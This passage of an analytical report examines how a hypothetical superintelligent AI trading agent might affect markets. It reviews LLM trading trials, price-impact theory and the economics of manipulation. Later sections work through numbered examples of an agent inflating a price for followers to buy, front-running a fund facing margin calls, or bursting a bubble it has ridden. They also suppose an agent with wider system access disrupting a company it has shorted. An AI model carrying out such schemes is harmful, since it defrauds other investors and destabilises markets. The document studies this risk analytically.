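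| Trader | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

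The models beat the index fund in 2022 mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2026, holding cash reduced their returns. If cash paid 3% over that period, an investor with half her money in the index fund and half in cash would have made about 7.6%, close to the best models' results, without choosing any shares.

Across all 91 runs, exposure to the market and to investment styles such as buying growth companies or recent winners accounted for a median 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha. On its own, this is weak evidence against skill, because one run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. A trader with a true alpha of 5% would need about eight years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any hidden skill in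 these agents as a group is probably very small.

Wang also compared every purchase and sale with 1,000 random trades in the same direction, on the same day, in other companies from the same sector. The runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected without skill. Five of the six models traded actively, and all five preferred shares with good news. But in tests with two of the models, the agents earned about as much with no headlines or with headlines about the wrong company.

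In the 2020 crash the agents behaved like positive-feedback traders. When the market peaked on 19 February, shares made up 69% of their portfolios on average. By 23 March, when prices were lowest, that share had dropped to 14%. It had climbed back only to 42% by the end of June, when most of the rebound was already over. A better trader could have profited by buying what they sold. If agents like these managed a large share of the market, their selling could also have made the fall deeper.

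### Thousands of agents at once

People already use such agents in large numbers. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two services that let users set up their own. On the first, 3,505 accounts used real money to trade 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that trade mostly on jokes and online fads) for three weeks in early 2026. All the agents used the model Qwen3-235B, and only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The accounts paid 2.3% on every trade, which made it much harder to profit.

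On the second service, agents traded mostly simulated money from June 2026. They lost $217,000 in seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of people on the same exchange.

About 43% of the agents' positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, but almost half of those closed at a loss. The agents typically used leverage of five times their stake in both calm and turbulent markets. An automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points a trade. However, none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made the agents profitable, so better engineering would reduce the losses without giving the agents an edge.

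The agents were also fairly predictable. The second service showed them a list that included the three assets with the biggest recent gains, and they were 1.75 times as likely to buy an asset that just made the top three as one that just missed it. On the first service, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within one hour on 1 March. An outsider who understood the software could have anticipated some of this buying. Evidently, agents can create a rush into one asset even if they have no trading skill.

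### Have newer models done better?

Most of these trials used models older or smaller than the strongest of late 2026. Alpha Arena's crypto season used the leading models of autumn 2025, and Agent Market Arena used even earlier ones. Wang tested six models, ranging from a small Llama model to mid-sized commercial ones.

In June 2026, Barton and colleagues tested models closer to the frontier, replaying 416 real trading situations with Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper models from the Qwen3.7 family. All three fell about 2.6 percentage points short of the best achievable result, with no measurable difference between them. When the researchers forced the models to trade and repeated the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with 90–95% for the Qwen models. Its choices were more consistent but no better, and it cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the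 Qwen models.

Other tests from 2026 also show little sign of a breakthrough. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max traded with simulated money for 30 days. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek both gained nearly 6% in one version of the test, but the models' ranking by return kept changing during the month. *LiveOption* (2026) tested option trading, and the typical result was a loss in every kind of task. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In it, the models handle financial requests from a simulated user and a language model judges them, so it is closer to a test of a financial assistant than to a trading record.

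### Firms that have beaten the market

Some computerised traders have beaten the market for decades. The best-known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a US firm whose programs search for statistical patterns in prices. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the fund's returns, which averaged about 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019).

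Renaissance has kept its Medallion fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits, because bigger trades would move prices against it. If the fund could reinvest everything at its 39% annual return, $10 billion would become about $270 billion in ten years. Renaissance's funds for outside investors have performed much worse. Even an extremely skilled trader can therefore stay small compared with the market.

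Medallion is exceptional, and quantitative funds can run into trouble at the same time. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a McCombs School of Business commentary on AI in investing, cites the "quant wobble" of summer 2025 as an example of what happens when many funds hold similar positions.

Professional firms also have advantages that the contest models lacked. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on the blog Magis, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that successful funds combine research into trading signals with careful portfolio construction and control of trading costs. Many of the funds' practical techniques are never published, so a language model may not be able to find them. The models do know the basics. The trading firm Optiver gave them its exam for interns and reported in *Where AI trading models work (and where they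 still fall short)* that they were "surprisingly good" at learning such material.

### What the trials imply about a much stronger trader

One explanation for the poor results is that trading differs from the problems AI has recently learned to solve. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and a correct proof stays correct. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns for convincing evidence of skill, and by then others may have found the same opportunity. The McCombs commentary argues that larger models and better prompts will not help, because describing the past fluently is different from predicting the future. Claude Fable 5's result fits this view, but all three models in that replay had the same information, which may have contained little that even a brilliant trader could use.

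The 16-year figure also applies to a single, slow strategy. Someone who makes many small, unrelated bets gets feedback much sooner. The 10,000 bets in the earlier example, each with a 51% chance of winning, would typically give a t-statistic of 2, and a fast program could place that many in a day. A superintelligent agent might therefore learn quickly in fast markets, although strategies that depend on very short-lived opportunities usually work only with limited amounts of money.

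These trials are also probably weak evidence of how a far stronger system would perform. Most of the models were general-purpose products that worked from public information and had no special training in trading. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Models also do better on some narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025.

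More importantly, the trials did not test the abilities that would make a trading agent dangerous. A $10,000 account is too small to move most prices. Nobody asked the agents to predict which funds would soon have to sell, or gave them enough money to make those funds sell sooner. The trials are good evidence that these models' general intelligence, combined with public prices and news, is not enough to beat the market, but they are weak evidence about what a superintelligent agent could do. Medallion's record shows that at least some markets can be beaten for a long time.

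Public contests may also be slow to show an improvement in AI traders, because anyone with a profitable method has a strong reason to keep it secret. Izydorczyk expects that when trading agents built on language models start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

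## How far can one trader move a price?

If a superintelligent agent had far more money than the accounts in the trading contests, its effect on a market would depend on how much further each extra million pushed a price and whether the price stayed there. Standard economic theory and the best data give different answers.

### Hiding among noise traders

The theory comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. His model has one informed trader, a crowd of noise traders and several competing market makers. In its simplest version they trade once:

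1. The informed trader learns the asset's true value, *v*. Everyone else knows only the average of the possible values, *p*₀, and their standard deviation, *σᵥ*.
2. The informed trader decides how many shares, *x*, to buy or sell. At the same time the noise traders place orders that add up to a random amount, *u*, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σᵤ*.
3. The market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*. They set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total, so on average they make neither a profit nor a loss.

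The resulting price follows a straight line:

*p* = *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*), where *λ* = *σᵥ* ÷ 2*σᵤ*

The slope, known as Kyle's lambda, is how much each share bought or sold moves the price. It is steep when the informed trader is likely to know something important, and gentle when there are many noise traders whose orders hide the informed trader's. Kyle proved that no other straight line gives an equilibrium, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proves that no curve does either.

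Suppose the average value is £10, its standard deviation is £1, and the noise traders' total has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Lambda is then £1 for every 20,000 shares. If the informed trader learns that the shares are really worth £11, these are the results to expect from different orders:

| Shares bought | Average price | Gain per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | £10.25 | 75p | £3,750 |
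| 10,000 | £10.50 | 50p | £5,000 |
| 15,000 | £10.75 | 25p | £3,750 |
| 20,000 | £11.00 | 0p | £0 |

The informed trader does best by buying 10,000 shares, which moves the price only halfway to the shares' true value. Buying more would raise the price of every share in the order.

If there are many rounds of trading, the informed trader buys a little in each. The price gradually reaches the true value, and when trading is continuous, the expected profit is twice that of a single round. The informed trader accounts for only a small part of the volume but still determines the final price, because the informed trader's orders all push the price in the same direction while the noise traders' orders largely cancel out.

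In Kyle's model, doubling the informed trader's knowledge advantage only doubles its expected profit, because market makers respond by doubling lambda. Profit is also proportional to the amount of noise trading, because it comes from noise traders' losses. A superintelligent agent that traded like Kyle's informed trader would bring prices closer to value, as Hall's value trader does.

### The square-root law

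In Kyle's model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. Real orders have less effect than that as they grow. Researchers use the word metaorder for a large order that a trader carries out in small pieces. On average, the price change between its start and its end roughly follows the square-root law:

relative price change ≈ *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q* ÷ *V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* is the market's total volume that day, *σ* is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement) and *Y* is a number close to 1.

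For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, and with *Y* equal to 1, buying a tenth of a day's volume raises the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. Buying twice as much raises it by 0.89%, which is 41% more. To double the impact, the trader has to buy four times as much. Spreading the purchase over more of the day makes little difference, as long as the purchase isn't too large a share of the trading while it lasts.

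Researchers long had trouble testing the law, because public records don't show which orders came from the same trader. In *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used Tokyo Stock Exchange records of every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with anonymous labels for the accounts. They estimated the exponent, which would be 1 for Kyle's straight line and 0.5 for a square root, for each frequently traded stock, separately before and after a 2015 system upgrade. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, and 0.500 after they corrected for a small statistical bias. They also found exponents of about one half for 1,293 individual active traders.

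The law therefore seems to hold no matter who is trading. In *The “double” square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested this another way with data from the same exchange. They shuffled the traders' identities to build artificial metaorders from unrelated people's orders, and still found the square-root law. They concluded that impact is essentially mechanical, meaning prices move because people trade, whatever those people know. If so, an agent with no information could move a price about as far as one that had seen tomorrow's company results.

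Nobody has fully explained why the square-root law holds. One theory is that a rising price draws out a growing number of waiting sellers. Bouchaud helped develop this theory, but in *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* he acknowledges that it predicts the square-root pattern will begin at orders hundreds of times larger than those where it actually begins. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) criticises a newer explanation for assuming that an order's average impact is about as large as the random variation in prices.

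The square-root law does not fit orders of every size. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, studied almost seven million US metaorders from 2007 to 2009. The law fitted well only over a range in which the largest orders were about 100 times the smallest. A logarithmic curve, which flattens out sooner, fitted over a range of almost 100,000 to one. *Crossover from linear to square-root market impact* (2018) found that the price impact of very small orders grows linearly with their size, as in Kyle's model.

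Evidence about huge orders is scarce. Zarinelli and colleagues excluded metaorders that made up 30% or more of trading while they were under way, and in Tokyo even orders for a tenth of the volume were fairly rare. An agent that bought several days' worth of trading volume would be far outside the tested range. Sato and Kanazawa also excluded thinly traded stocks and days when the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers took effect. We therefore know the law best in calm, busy markets, where a crash is least likely.

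Estimates of *Y* vary too. The Tokyo average was 0.84, with volatility measured as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) examined 178 days of Apple share trading and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. It estimated *Y* at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, though Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous orders belonged together. With a *Y* of 0.34, buying a tenth of a day's volume in the earlier example would raise the price by only 0.21%.

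### How much of the move lasts

When a large buyer stops, the price usually falls part of the way back. Zarinelli and colleagues found that about two thirds of the peak price impact remained on average, so a rise of 0.63% would shrink to about 0.42%. In Kyle's model all of the impact lasts, because it reflects what market makers have learned from the orders.

Lasting impact is hard to measure because prices move by much more than 0.42% for other reasons. Investors also often buy the same shares at the same time, which can make one buyer's impact seem to last longer than it does. Zarinelli and colleagues cite a study that adjusted for such effects and found that the impact eventually fell to zero.

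Bouchaud argues in *Markets never forget* that a trade's impact on the price fades over days or weeks, but only partly. He thinks some of it lasts because nobody knows exactly what an asset is worth. Traders treat the market price as evidence of what others believe, so after a price rise they want more for their own shares, even if the buyer who caused it knew nothing about their value. He also cites an estimate by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that buying $1 of US shares adds about $5 to the total value of the market over several months. On that estimate, it would take $120 billion of purchases to add a lasting 1% to a market worth $60 trillion.

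If Bouchaud is right, a rich enough agent could keep prices away from value for a long time, though it might not make money by doing so.

### Buying and then selling

Suppose that every 1,000 shares bought raise a price permanently by 1p, and every 1,000 sold lower it permanently by 1p. The price starts at £10, and a trader buys 100,000 shares in many small orders. The price rises to £11, so the trader pays an average of £10.50 per share. The trader then sells all the shares in the same way. The price falls back to £10, so the shares sell for an average of £10.50 and the trader breaks even.

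The same result holds whenever each share traded moves the price by a fixed amount, *k*. Buying *Q* shares from a starting price of *P* costs an average of *P* + *kQ*/2 per share, and selling them brings in the same average.

Costs turn this into a loss. If the best buying and selling prices are 2p apart, the round trip costs £2,000. Trading in larger pieces increases the loss. In blocks of 10,000 shares, each priced after its own impact, the trader would pay an average of £10.55 a share, receive £10.45 and lose £10,000. Any temporary impact adds to the loss, because it raises the price the trader pays and lowers the price the trader receives.

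In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) considered a trader who has no idea what an asset is worth but knows exactly how orders move its price. They showed that if the lasting impact of orders doesn't change over time, it must be proportional to order size. Otherwise, given enough chances to trade, the trader can expect to profit by buying and selling equal amounts of the asset.

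To see why, suppose each order permanently moves the price by a number of pence equal to the square root of the number of shares in it. Buying 100 shares one at a time raises the price by 100p, and the shares cost an average of 50.5p more than the starting price. Selling all 100 in a single order lowers the price by only 10p, so they sell for 90p more than the starting price. The trader makes £39.50 and can repeat the process.

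Traders can't make this easy profit from the square-root law in practice. The law applies to the whole metaorder, so splitting a purchase into single shares doesn't multiply its impact, and some of the impact fades. In 2010 Jim Gatheral worked out conditions that the shape of the impact and the speed of its fading must meet to rule out profitable round trips. For example, if the impact follows a curve and fades by a constant percentage each second, a fast enough trader can profit by finishing a round trip before much of the impact has faded. According to *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016), later research showed that curved impact has to fade extremely steeply at first, and that some models meet Gatheral's conditions but still allow manipulation.

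Other models avoid the problem. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), a price movement attracts orders in the opposite direction, and no round trip is profitable by the model's measure of cost. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) shows that, under some assumptions, even lasting impact can be nonlinear without allowing manipulation.

These results are mainly tests of models. When economists find an easy profit in a model, they usually conclude that the model is wrong, because real traders would already have taken the money. That is a good reason to doubt that simple tricks would work in real markets, but a weaker reason to doubt a trick that only a superintelligent agent could find.

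We can use the square-root law to estimate the cost of buying shares and then selling them. Suppose an agent buys a tenth of a day's volume, and the price rises along the square-root curve to a peak 0.63% above where it started. On average, the agent pays two thirds of that rise, or 0.42% more than the starting price. It waits until the price has fallen back to 0.42% above the start, then sells. Its sales lower the price by 0.42% on average, so it receives roughly the starting price for its shares. The agent loses about 0.42%, or $4.2 million on a $1 billion purchase, unless followers have pushed the price up further before it sells.

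Huberman and Stanzl also found that round trips can be profitable if the market becomes much more liquid partway through. In one of their examples, the price starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every unit bought in the first two periods, but orders in the third period don't move it. A trader can buy five units at 15 and five more at 20, spending 175, then sell all ten at 20 for 200. Kyle had already seen that if his market became more liquid, the informed trader could make unlimited profits by first pushing the price the wrong way, so with continuous trading his lambda has to stay constant.

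An agent that could predict when liquidity would return might try this in a real market, but the price would have to stay high until then. Returning market makers could quote lower prices if they realised that a few orders in a thin market had caused the rise.

### Why depth matters more than size

Kyle defined a market's depth as the size of the order needed to move the price by one unit of money, or 1/*λ*. In the earlier example, depth was 20,000 shares. Suppose an alarming rumour triples the uncertainty about the asset's value, while noise trading falls by half. Lambda becomes six times as large, so a purchase of 10,000 shares, which used to raise the price by 50p, now raises it by £3. The price moves further because market makers have more reason to fear that the buyer knows something they don't, even though the buyer has no more money than before.

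Even on ordinary days, only a small part of a market's liquidity is visible. Maitrier and colleagues found that, for the most liquid Tokyo stocks, typically only about 0.01% of a day's volume was available at the best price. An order for a tenth of the day's volume is 1,000 times as large, so filling it depends on other traders making new offers. In Tokyo, other traders generally did so, but they tended to raise their prices after each purchase.

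The square-root law describes markets in which traders keep replacing those offers. If they stop, as many did in the flash crash of May 2010, even a modest order can use up the remaining offers and move the price much further than the law predicts.

An agent could therefore gain more from good timing than from extra money. Under the square-root law, it would need an order 36 times as large to move the price six times as far. In the rumour example, an order of the original size moved it that far. But if the agent has to sell while the market is still thin, before other traders return, its sales will push the price down just as sharply.

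### How much money it would take

The square-root law can also give the size of the order needed for a particular price change. If *Y* is 1, then:

*Q* ≈ *V* × (price change ÷ *σ*)²

The volumes and volatilities in this table are round figures chosen for illustration, so the results only give a sense of scale:

| Market | Daily volume | Daily volatility | Order to move price 0.25% | Order to move price 1% |
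|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company's shares | $5 million | 4% | $20,000 | $310,000 |
| Very large company's shares | $10 billion | 2% | $160 million | $2.5 billion |
| Large government bond market | $1 trillion | 0.5% | $250 billion | $4 trillion |

A wealthy individual could move the small company's shares by 1%. Moving the very large company's shares that far would take a big fund, perhaps one the size of Medallion. Moving the bond market by 1% would take four days' worth of trading, which is much larger than the orders on which researchers have tested the law. Most of those tests also used shares or futures, so even the $250 billion figure is an extrapolation. Individual bonds trade much less than the whole market, so they would take less money to move.

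The estimates are very sensitive to *Y*. If *Y* were 0.34, as in Vasaikar's corrected estimate for Apple, every order in the table would have to be almost nine times as large. If market depth suddenly fell, much smaller orders could be enough to move the price as far.

With leverage of ten to one, an agent could buy $2.5 billion of shares with $250 million of its own money. If lenders let it borrow 98% of the cost of government bonds, it could buy $250 billion of them with $5 billion. But a 2% fall in their price would then wipe out the $5 billion, and lenders would probably make margin calls well before that.

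## When does it pay to push a price away from value?

An agent with enough borrowed money could move a large market, but it would profit only if other people bought after it had bought, or sold after it had sold. Economists have long disagreed about how often a skilled trader can rely on that.

### Do profitable traders steady prices?

In 1953, Milton Friedman made the best-known argument that speculation stabilises prices. A speculator makes money by buying when the price is low and selling when it is high. The buying raises low prices and the selling lowers high ones, so profitable speculation should make prices steadier. Someone who did the opposite would make the swings bigger, but would also lose money. Friedman wrote that calling speculation destabilising was "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". If he was right, the more a superintelligent trader earned, the better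 it would be for markets.

In *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (1986), Hart and Kreps found a gap in this argument. Speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which may not be when it is low. In their example, 100 units of a commodity such as wheat arrive in each period and normally sell for $10. In one period out of a hundred, demand is so strong that the price reaches $1,000. A warning sign always appears just before this happens, but nine out of ten warnings are false.

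When speculators see a warning, they buy 50 units for $500 and store them, although two fifths will spoil. If the warning is correct, they sell the remaining 30 units for $30,000. If it is false, they get at most $300 for them, and their selling can push the price down to $9, lower than it ever falls without them. They lose money nine times in ten, but on average they get back more than $3,000 for every $500 they spend. Their trading is therefore rational, but it makes the price less stable.

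Hart and Kreps admitted that they had chosen the numbers to give a stark result, and they claimed only that speculation can destabilise prices. They also found that even speculators who know future demand perfectly, but only for the next few periods, can make prices less stable. If speculators can see far enough ahead, they steady prices, at least in a weak sense, which is mildly reassuring about a trader with extraordinary foresight.

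However, the speculators in this model are small and compete with one another. Earlier counterexamples to Friedman relied on a few large speculators, or on other people having irrational expectations, and Hart and Kreps wanted to show that neither was necessary. Those older assumptions are more realistic for a dominant agent trading against ordinary people. *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, a later paper by Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang with the same main title, models one speculator with access to storage who faces two large sellers. By combining different types of order, the speculator can lower the price while buying and raise it while selling. This makes the sellers worse off, but consumers gain. Consumers also gained in Hart and Kreps's example, so a less stable price is not always harmful.

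The second part of Friedman's argument is that people who trade badly run out of money and disappear. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that they might not. The unpredictable beliefs of these noise traders make prices riskier, which discourages better-informed traders from betting heavily against them. The noise traders bear more of this risk and can earn higher average returns as a result. An agent that profits from other people's mistakes might therefore keep finding mistakes to exploit.

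### Buying before the followers do

The same economists described a more direct way to profit from an inflated price. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), informed speculators know that positive-feedback traders will buy after a price rise. When good news arrives, the speculators buy more than the news justifies, which raises the price. The positive-feedback traders then buy, and the speculators sell to them above value.

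Speculators who buy early can push a price far above value. Suppose news makes a share worth $1 more. Followers buy 50,000 shares for every dollar the price has already risen, and everyone else will sell a total of 100,000 shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds value. If nobody trades early, the price rises by $1 when the news becomes public, and the followers react too late to matter. If speculators buy early, the price has to rise by $2 before supply matches demand. At that point the followers want 100,000 shares, and the others will sell 100,000 because the price is $1 above value. If the followers bought 80,000 shares for every dollar of the rise, the price would have to rise by $5.

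De Long and colleagues found that adding forward-looking speculators can make prices more volatile, because their early buying prompts the followers to buy. But the result depends on which traders learn what, and when. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and a further piece of news to the model. Prices can then overreact, underreact or move in the wrong direction, and speculation steadies them in some cases.

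The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model start from real news, but a large agent could try to start the rise by itself. We can put the earlier round trip of 100,000 shares in dollars by assuming a permanent price impact of 1 cent for every 1,000 shares traded. The price starts at $10, equal to the share's value.

1. The agent buys 100,000 shares in many small orders. The price rises to $11, and the agent pays an average of $10.50.
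2. Followers notice the rise and buy 20,000 shares. The price reaches $11.20.
3. The agent sells its 100,000 shares. The price falls to $10.20, and the agent receives an average of $10.70.

The agent makes 20 cents a share, or $20,000. In general, its profit before costs is *k* × *Q* × *F*, where *k* is how much each share bought moves the price, *Q* is the number of shares the agent buys and *F* is the number the followers buy. The followers don't need to buy many shares. In this example they buy only a fifth as many as the agent.

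However, they lose $22,000 if the price later returns to $10, because they pay an average of $11.10 a share. The agent gets $20,000 of this, and the other traders as a group get the remaining $2,000. Those who sold to the agent as the price rose made money. A market maker who bought from the agent as the price fell, at an average of $10.70, and still held the shares when the price returned to $10 would also lose money.

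The scheme is fragile because the agent has to commit more than $1 million before it knows what anyone else will do. The next table shows how the agent's profit changes if others behave differently.

| What the others do | Agent's average selling price | Agent's profit before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Followers buy 20,000 shares and keep them | $10.70 | $20,000 |
| Followers buy 20,000, then sell them when the agent is halfway through selling | $10.60 | $10,000 |
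| Nobody follows | $10.50 | $0 |
| Followers buy 20,000, but value traders sell 30,000 before the agent starts selling | $10.40 | −$10,000 |

The second row describes a real danger, since the agent's own selling can prompt the followers to sell too. The last row illustrates Friedman's argument. Anyone who knows the share is worth $10 has a reason to sell at $11.20, and a rival machine might recognise the pattern and sell first. Trading in blocks of 10,000 shares would again cost $10,000, half of the profit. Better prediction would help the agent most in choosing its moment, by finding a share that many people will chase but few can value.

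Brokers on Pakistan's main stock exchange seem to have run such a scheme for years without any unusual intelligence. In *Unchecked Intermediaries*, Khwaja and Mian (2004) examined every broker's daily trades in each share on the Karachi exchange over 32 months. Brokers trading for themselves earned annual returns 50 to 90 percentage points higher than those of outside investors. When prices were low, these brokers traded back and forth among themselves, and prices then tended to rise. Outsiders did most of the trading when prices were high, and prices tended to fall after the brokers had left.

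Khwaja and Mian considered two innocent explanations for the brokers' profits, private information and a fair reward for acting as market makers. Private information would not explain why brokers kept both buying and selling with other brokers, since an informed trader would have had reason to do only one. Khwaja and Mian put the transfer from outsiders at about $100 million a year, or 44% of the brokers' total earnings. The brokers also had two advantages that an agent in New York or London would lack, as they held most of the seats on the exchange's board and the authorities had hardly ever prosecuted a broker.

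### Riding a bubble

An agent can also make money from an overpriced market without pushing it up. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) examines why skilled traders don't end bubbles. In its model, a price first rises quickly for good reasons, such as a new technology. At some unknown moment it overtakes the asset's value, and overconfident investors keep it rising. Skilled traders notice one after another, but none knows whether they were among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold.

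Each skilled trader would like to sell just before the bubble bursts, and until then it pays to stay invested. Suppose the bubble is growing by 2% a month and a crash would cost 20%. If there is a 5% chance of a crash in the next month, a trader who stays will gain 0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 20% = 0.9% on average. Selling becomes the better choice only when the chance of a crash exceeds about 9%. The bubble can therefore keep growing after every skilled trader has recognised it, even if together they have enough money to end it. If their opinions about the timing differ widely enough, the bubble lasts until something other than their selling ends it.

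The model also explains why news with little bearing on value can cause a crash: it gives everyone the same moment to sell. An agent that could tell how many others had already sold would have a large advantage, because the last trader out before the crash makes the most money.

Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that no trader is big enough to burst the bubble alone, but a dominant agent might be. It could let the bubble grow, sell its shares gradually, bet on a fall and then sell enough to start one. This would end the bubble, as Friedman would have hoped, but only after the agent had let it do more damage. Their model doesn't cover this case, and the agent would still need buyers while it was getting out.

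Hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the bubble of the late 1990s. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the share holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to US regulators from 1998 to 2000. The Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales quadrupled in about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year. These shares made up a larger proportion of the funds' holdings than of the market as a whole, and the funds' exposure was greatest in September 1999, about six months before prices peaked. The funds also tended to sell individual shares before their prices collapsed.

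A portfolio that copied the funds' technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, which compounds to about 19% a year. The funds had no such advantage in other sectors, so Brunnermeier and Nagel think they were predicting the mood of other investors. The evidence is mostly descriptive, and it doesn't show that hedge funds inflated the bubble. Even the largest funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while all Nasdaq shares together were worth more than $5 trillion.

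Even famous investors struggled to time the technology bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overpriced but held them too long and resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares, fell behind its rivals and closed before the bubble burst. A trader who is right too early can lose clients as well as money, which is one reason skilled traders may buy shares they think are overpriced. A superintelligent agent trading its owner's money would face less of this pressure.

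### Selling ahead of someone who has to sell

In the feedback-trader scheme, the followers may never come, but a fund that has received a margin call has to sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market in which other large traders know that a fund will have to sell. In the model, these traders sell first and buy back later, rather than supporting the price by buying the fund's holdings cheaply as it sells.

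In an example with the same price impact as before, a fund has to sell 100,000 shares, and an agent finds out in time to act.

| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows 50,000 shares and sells them | $10.00 | $9.50 | $9.75 |
| The fund sells 100,000 shares | $9.50 | $8.50 | $9.00 |
| The agent buys 50,000 shares and returns them | $8.50 | $9.00 | $8.75 |

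The agent makes $1 a share, or $50,000. Without the agent, the fund would have sold at an average of $9.50, so the agent's trading costs it $50,000. The price also falls as low as $8.50, whereas the fund's sales alone would have taken it only to $9. The formula for the agent's profit is the same as in the feedback-trader scheme, with the fund's forced sales in place of the followers' purchases.

The agent might even cause the fund's difficulties. If the fund's lender makes a margin call whenever the price falls to $9.60, the agent's first sales are enough to trigger one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a trader can profit from setting off another trader's crisis, and that the resulting fall in price can push more traders into trouble. This mechanism is a more precise version of Hall's fear about "Flo".

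For predation to pay well, the market must be illiquid and the fund's position must be large compared with what other traders can buy. If a few well-funded investors were ready to buy at $9.90, the price would hardly fall and the agent would gain almost nothing. Predation is also most severe when there are few predators, so a single superintelligent agent would be more dangerous in this respect than many equal ones, which would compete for the same profit. The model's large traders steady prices most of the time and destabilise them only in a crisis, so a long record of calm trading would not prove that an agent was harmless.

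Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite several real cases, though the evidence is partly anecdotal. *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with the hedge fund LTCM sold the same assets when it was in trouble in 1998. An official US report on the 1987 crash found that some aggressive institutions had sold because they expected investors with mechanical selling strategies to sell next. Large funds limit how much they reveal about their positions because of this danger. Such secrecy may help less against an agent that can work out a fund's holdings from its trades and borrowing than against a predator that relies on gossip.

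### Deeds, lies and trades

Predatory traders profit from someone else's price impact, but manipulators have to move the price themselves. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) distinguishes three ways to do this: taking an action that changes what a company is worth or seems to be worth, spreading false information, or simply buying and selling.

A manager manipulates by action if he shorts his own company's shares, closes a profitable factory and reopens it after buying the shares back. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made this harder by banning managers from shorting their own firm's shares. The Act also banned the release of false information about a firm, as Allen and Gale note in *Stock Price Manipulation*, another version of their paper. A program that can only place orders cannot close a factory, but a superintelligent agent with wider access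 to computer systems might be able to disrupt a company whose shares it had shorted.

False information can move prices at very little cost. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by nearly 1% within minutes, losing about $136 billion in market value. It recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. By contrast, the square-root law implies that a trader might need an order worth billions of dollars to move the shares of one very large company by 1%.

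A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, and its motive appears to have been political. If the hackers had wanted money, they could have shorted index futures beforehand. A position of $100 million would have earned them nearly $1 million if they had closed it in the few minutes before prices recovered. So even a lie that moves the whole market pays well only if the liar has a large position and closes it at the right moment. Those trades would also leave a record for investigators.

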